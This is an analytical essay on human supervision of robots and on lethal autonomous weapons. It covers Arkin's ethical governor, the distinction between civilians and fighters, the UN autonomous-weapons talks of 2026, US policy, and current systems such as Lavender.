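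Suppose a hospital used such a robot on patients with a surgeon watching. Once the scissors began to close on the wrong duct, she would have a fraction of a second to stop them, which is hardly better than Vasquez's position. But before cutting anything, surgeons are already supposed to clear away enough tissue to be sure which structures are the duct and artery leading to the gallbladder. The robot could stop at that point and wait until the surgeon had identified them herself. She would then be checking the most important decision, with the time, clear view and training to disagree.

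A robot already used to treat enlarged prostates divides the work in a similar way. The surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, and the robot cuts it away with a jet of water. She watches and can stop it, but most of her control comes from drawing the plan, which she can do slowly.

This division also makes it clearer who is responsible if the robot injures a patient. The surgeon is responsible if she approved cutting the wrong duct, and the manufacturer is responsible if the robot cut somewhere she hadn't approved. The hospital is responsible for making sure she is trained, rested and watching only one operation. It also has to make sure she performs enough operations herself to be able to take over from the robot. Otherwise, in ten years it may employ supervisors who have hardly ever removed a gallbladder.

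### When supervision is real and when it is formal

A supervisor makes a robot more acceptable if she would notice a serious mistake in time, has the knowledge to recognise it, and can stop the robot without being punished for the delay. A surgeon who approves a cut can meet these requirements, and so can a nurse who gets a few calls a night about patients who refuse their medicine, provided she can go and talk to them. Supervision is a formality if the supervisor has two seconds per decision, sees only the robot's own summary, or has to justify every disagreement to a manager who wants to free up beds.

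Institutions can test whether a robot's human supervisor catches its mistakes. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them, and a hospital could give a robot's supervisor some wrong recommendations in a simulation and count how many she catches. If she catches few, the hospital should not count her as a safeguard. It could redesign her job or limit the robot to a narrower task. Otherwise, the robot has to be safe enough to work without her, as a driverless taxi must be.

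Ben Green, who studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, warned in 2022 that such rules can do harm by making a bad system look safe. For the same reason, formal supervision is often worse than none. It lets a company sell a robot that is not good enough to work alone, and blame the supervisor when the robot fails.

Asaro defends a right to be heard, which means some decisions need a person even if that person does not make them more accurate. If a robot reports a patient at three in the morning, someone can hear the patient's objection at breakfast, as long as that person has the authority to tell the robot not to do it again.

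## Robots that decide to kill

No appeal can reverse an autonomous weapon's decision once it has killed someone. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, still thinks such weapons could one day save civilians, because soldiers kill many civilians by mistake or in anger. He claims that a robot could obey the laws of war more reliably than people do, but not that it would understand why killing a civilian is wrong.

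### Arkin's case for robots that obey the laws of war

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin first argues that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a suicide bomber or a father who missed the sign. If the driver is a bomber and the soldier waits, the soldier may die. A robot could wait, because the army can replace it.

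A robot also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It could have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources before firing. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to see what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought a fighter was descending to attack them, although the ship's own data showed the aircraft climbing. Finally, robots that work alongside soldiers could report any abuses they record.

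In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report funded by the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) adopt Arkin's aim of a robot that behaves better than soldiers rather than perfectly. They think this standard looks low, given how often soldiers break the rules, but that meeting it would matter a great deal.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a mental health team that surveyed 1,320 US soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq for the Army's Surgeon General in 2006. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. About 17 percent thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily.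 Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so.

The link with anger supports Arkin's view, but the survey provides little evidence about killing because it measured attitudes and minor abuse in one war and did not count unlawful killings of civilians. A calm robot could also make many of the mistakes that kill civilians, such as taking a farmer's shovel for a rifle.

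Emotions can prevent atrocities too. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got them out. Arkin wants robots to be able to refuse unlawful orders, but the army that gives the orders also controls the software. A government that wanted a massacre could disable this ability in every robot at once, but it cannot remove its soldiers' consciences.

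### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues designed a program, the *ethical governor*, that checks every attack a robot is about to make. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan describe it in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). It works roughly as follows:

1. Before the mission, people translate the laws of war and the army's own rules of engagement into constraints. Each constraint is either a prohibition, such as "do not attack in a cemetery", or an obligation, such as "attack enemy vehicles in this area". A person authorises the mission and accepts responsibility for it.
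2. When the robot's control software proposes an attack, the governor collects the relevant evidence about the target, the place and the mission.
3. If the attack would violate any prohibition, the governor blocks it.
4. If no obligation requires the attack, the governor also blocks it.
5. If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions. It looks for a combination that would probably destroy the target without causing more civilian harm than the target's military importance justifies. If there is none, it blocks the attack.

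The robot therefore does not shoot unless it has a positive reason to. This is stricter than Bringsjord's minimum requirement, under which a robot may do anything it can prove permissible. It is also stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack many targets they have no duty to attack.

Suppose that the robot has found an enemy truck which it has an obligation to destroy. The commander requires at least an 80 percent chance of success and has decided that the truck justifies at most two civilian deaths. The robot's options, with invented numbers, are:

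| Weapon | Chance of destroying the truck | Expected civilian deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 95% | 8 | too many deaths |
| Small missile | 85% | 1 | acceptable |
| Gun | 40% | 0 | too likely to fail |

The governor chooses the missile. If a bus then stops beside the truck and the missile's expected toll rises to four, the governor blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tested the governor in a computer simulation of an unmanned aircraft. One scenario came from Afghanistan in 2006, when American forces saw about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral and did not attack, reportedly because their rules prohibited attacks on cemeteries. In the simulation, the governor blocked the attack. In another scenario, enemy vehicles had stopped near civilian buildings, and the governor searched for a way to destroy them while limiting harm to civilians.

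The simulation shows that the program can apply its rules when researchers supply correct facts about who and what is on the ground, but not that a robot could obtain those facts itself. The Andersons' Nao robot similarly depended on a doctor's estimates, but a doctor knows her patient, while an army often does not know who is in a building.

The team also built an "ethical adaptor", which gives the robot a number that works somewhat like guilt. The number rises if an attack kills more civilians than the robot predicted, and when it gets high enough, the robot is no longer allowed to use some of its weapons. This is a sensible safeguard, but it takes effect only after civilians have died, and it works only if someone counts the deaths correctly.

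In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin supports a moratorium on deploying such robots until they meet international standards. He opposes a permanent ban because it would lead to more civilian deaths if later robots turned out to be better than soldiers. He also expects the first suitable jobs to be narrow, such as countering snipers, with robots working beside soldiers instead of replacing them.

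### Telling civilians from fighters

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers are protected if they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. So whether it is lawful to shoot someone often depends on what they are doing and what they intend, which a robot cannot determine from camera images of their clothes.

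Even a very accurate machine would choose many wrong targets where fighters are rare. Suppose a town has 980 civilians and 20 fighters, and a drone classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It will identify about 20 fighters and 10 civilians as fighters, so roughly a third of its targets will be civilians. To reduce that share to 1 percent, the drone could misclassify only about one civilian in 5,000.

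Arkin could reply that soldiers face the same arithmetic, and that a robot with no need to defend itself can look again before it shoots. This is a fair reply if the second look provides new information, such as a view of the man's other hand. But if the software mistakes a shovel for a rifle because of its shape, it will probably make the same mistake a minute later. An army may also be less willing than Arkin hopes to risk expensive robots by having them wait, especially if the enemy learns that they never shoot first.

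Another reply is to ban any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argues for this in *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law, including by killing soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

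The ICRC would also limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships, because their status does not depend on how they are being used at the time. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but the troops may have got off by the time the weapon strikes.

Limiting targets to objects reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The system classified the British jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

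### Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage

An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the military advantage. The law sets no numerical limit. Armies already use software to estimate how many civilians a bomb will kill, but somebody must judge whether destroying a particular bridge is worth the lives of five people in the houses beside it.

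Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), reply that people can make this judgement in advance. Commanders could set cautious limits on how much civilian harm each type of target justifies, and the weapon would only have to estimate the harm. The governor works the same way. This approach has an advantage over a commander's unspoken judgement, because investigators could read the limit afterwards and ask who chose it.

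However, a target's importance can change faster than the settings. Suppose a commander decides at dawn that destroying an ammunition truck justifies two civilian deaths because the enemy plans to attack at noon. If the enemy calls off the attack at eleven, the truck matters much less, but a weapon with the dawn setting would still kill two people to destroy it. A commander could avoid most such cases by letting the weapon operate for only twenty minutes at a time, or only where there are no civilians, such as an empty stretch of sea.

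### Weapons with effects that nobody can predict

A commander cannot judge whether an attack is lawful without a reasonable idea of what the weapon will do. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also wants to require tests in realistic and varied conditions.

Careful testing and clear limits on time and area are a good answer for a single weapon, particularly if it cannot learn new behaviour after the tests. Armies have their own reasons to want predictable weapons, including preventing more deaths like those of the three airmen.

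Testing is a weaker safeguard when two enemies' autonomous weapons meet, because neither side can test against the other's secret software. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who helped write the first American policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war". He compares it to the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but enemies have no common authority that could halt a battle.

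### Easier wars and wider spread

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) warns that these weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and spread to armed groups. Both dangers would remain even if every weapon worked perfectly. The resolution also recognises that new technology could help protect civilians.

Governments may go to war more readily if they expect few of their own soldiers to die. Lin and colleagues list this among the main worries about military robots. Defenders can answer that body armour has the same effect, and nobody thinks armies should give it up. Remote-controlled drones already keep their pilots safe, so autonomy adds only part of the effect. But each remote-controlled drone or small group of drones needs a pilot, while one person could launch thousands of autonomous ones. A shortage of willing soldiers has sometimes limited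 what a government could do to its neighbours or its own citizens, and autonomous weapons would weaken that limit. The ethical governor cannot help with this, because it checks individual attacks and not the decision to go to war.

The ICRC points out, from experience with other weapons, that armed groups may acquire, modify and misuse the autonomous weapons that states develop. Criminals and police forces could use them as well. Armed groups ignore treaties and can build crude weapons from commercial drones. But a home-made drone is probably less reliable and harder to produce in large numbers than one from a weapons factory, and states can control their factories.

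The *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft from the experts in the UN talks, said that states should not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures. In September 2026 the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing. According to a transcript from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers and diversion.

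### What armies use now

Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because the crew may have only seconds to react. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Both weapons target objects, although the Harpy may also kill the radar's operators.

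It is much less clear whether autonomous weapons have sought out and attacked people. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and that the drones could attack without a link to an operator. The investigators did not establish that a drone had chosen a victim by itself, and the Turkish manufacturer denied that its drones could do so.

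Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, from September 2026, describes growing alarm about the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. But public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. Someone who sees a drone hit a truck cannot tell whether a pilot steered the drone, a pilot chose the truck and software steered the drone, or software did both.

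The best-documented use of autonomy in Ukraine is the middle option, in which an operator selects a target on a screen and the drone's software follows it over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, describes this use in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) and reports that it raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Since a person selects the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. But the step to full autonomy is small, because software that can follow a tank already does part of what is needed to find one.

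Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza propose targets to people but do not carry out attacks themselves (Prompt Media, 2026). In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that they often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

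If the officers' account is accurate, up to 3,700 people were wrongly on the list, and the human approval was largely a formality. A treaty that covered only weapons that attack without human approval would not apply to Lavender, even though a man it wrongly marked was not much safer than he would have been if an autonomous drone had been choosing targets.

### The experts' report of September 2026

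States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a non-binding report with elements for a possible agreement. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to diplomats the following week. In the session's transcript, published under the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, confirm that the laws of war apply, require human judgement, and include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

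Whether a system fits the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, not on what its makers designed it for, so a manufacturer can't escape the rules by calling its product a surveillance drone. In a UN-transcribed session on the day of adoption, the chair explained how this works for groups of targets. If officers send a weapon against a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they give the weapon a category, such as tanks, and it finds its own examples, it counts as autonomous.

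The states argued hardest about human control. Human Rights Watch, in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), lists what the draft included at the beginning of September:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
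- a guarantee that only a person can change the targets or the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon

In March 2026, US delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. They argued that existing law does not require human control and that requiring it could restrict legitimate military capabilities. In September, the chair and Türkiye's delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment", which applies "human" only to judgement. Human Rights Watch had asked the states to apply it to both, and the difference matters because software can also control a weapon.

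Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that the law requires human control and judgement, but blames Russia, the United States and others for weakening the rest. The final version does not mention ethical considerations or the weapons' design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The chair maintained that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

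Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report's wording on control creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control over a weapon. Russia also calls human control important, but says each state should decide what form it takes. An army could therefore accept the report without changing anything, which probably helps explain why so many governments could agree to it.

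### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, says that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

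The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Infocom, a Greek news site, reports that Russia's procedural objections had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, and that diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. They agreed that the experts would spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and then recommend whether it should be binding.

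Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports, and reminded governments that 163 states had voted in a General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument.

The two sides disagree about the facts as well as the law. Russia told the other parties in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that under existing law autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does. Arkin makes the same argument but also calls for a moratorium. States that want a treaty doubt that armies will apply general standards such as "excessive" in the same way to attacks by machines. Austria warned of many different national interpretations. China welcomed the report and supports developing rules by consensus, but the Lieber Institute's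 *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's commitment to human control leaves ample room for interpretation.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as other governments did for the treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the coalition that campaigns for a ban, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate by August, and more than 95 backed a treaty at the conference. Supporters could agree on stronger rules without Russia or the United States, but neither country joined the two earlier treaties. States that sign may also leave later, as several European countries left the mine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine.

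### American policy

The US Department of Defense has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, so a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon, without approving each target. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

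The directive also requires realistic testing, training for operators and legal review. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

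These requirements are serious and resemble approval before sale, except that the buyer gives the approval. An army that wants a weapon quickly has a motive to approve it. The department can also rewrite its directive without asking Congress or any other country, which is why supporters of a treaty do not accept national policies as a substitute.

### Conditions that a weapon could meet

Three kinds of weapon show how far the conditions for care robots and driverless cars apply in war: a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, a drone that hunts radars, and a drone that hunts enemy fighters on foot.

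| Condition | Missile defence | Radar hunter | Hunter of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job is narrow and well understood | yes | yes, in a small area for a short time | no |
| Experts agree on the right action | mostly | mostly, away from civilians | no |
| Tests can show that it makes few mistakes | largely | partly | hardly |
| A person can step in before harm occurs | sometimes | only with a working link | only with a working link |
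| The people at risk can make themselves heard | pilots, by radio or transponder | no | only if it recognises surrender |

The missile defence gun does best, because its targets are fast, distinctive and usually unmanned. It could satisfy the Andersons' demand for explicit principles, since "shoot at objects that approach the ship at this speed from this direction" is a rule anyone can read. It can still hit an aircraft, so the crew should switch it on only when they expect an attack.

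The drone that hunts people meets almost none of the conditions. Its designers could give it explicit rules like the governor's, and the officer who launches it can answer for the risk she took, so there need not be a responsibility gap. But meaningful human control requires her to understand the weapon, and she does not understand it if nobody knows how often it mistakes civilians for fighters. Those who think such a killing violates the victim's dignity would object even if that rate were known.

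Arkin wants to hold robotic weapons to the standard for driverless cars, which is doing less harm than people. It would take about 300 correct attacks in a row to be 95 percent confident that a weapon picks the wrong target less than 1 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). An army could stage 300 trials with actors and dummies. But unlike pedestrians near a driverless car, enemies will try to confuse the weapon by hiding among civilians, wearing false uniforms and studying its mistakes, so results from the first month of a war might no longer hold in the sixth.

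Real attacks would be better evidence if someone independent investigated them. Police and insurers investigate car crashes, and witnesses and the injured can usually say what happened, but after a drone strike the army that fired may be the only party with the recordings, and it may count every dead man as a fighter. Comparing robots with humans is hard for the same reason, since nobody has reliable figures for how often soldiers shoot the wrong person. Arkin's moratorium is supposed to last until robots meet international standards, but the experts, who have two more years to work on an instrument, have not agreed on a maximum error rate or on who would measure it.
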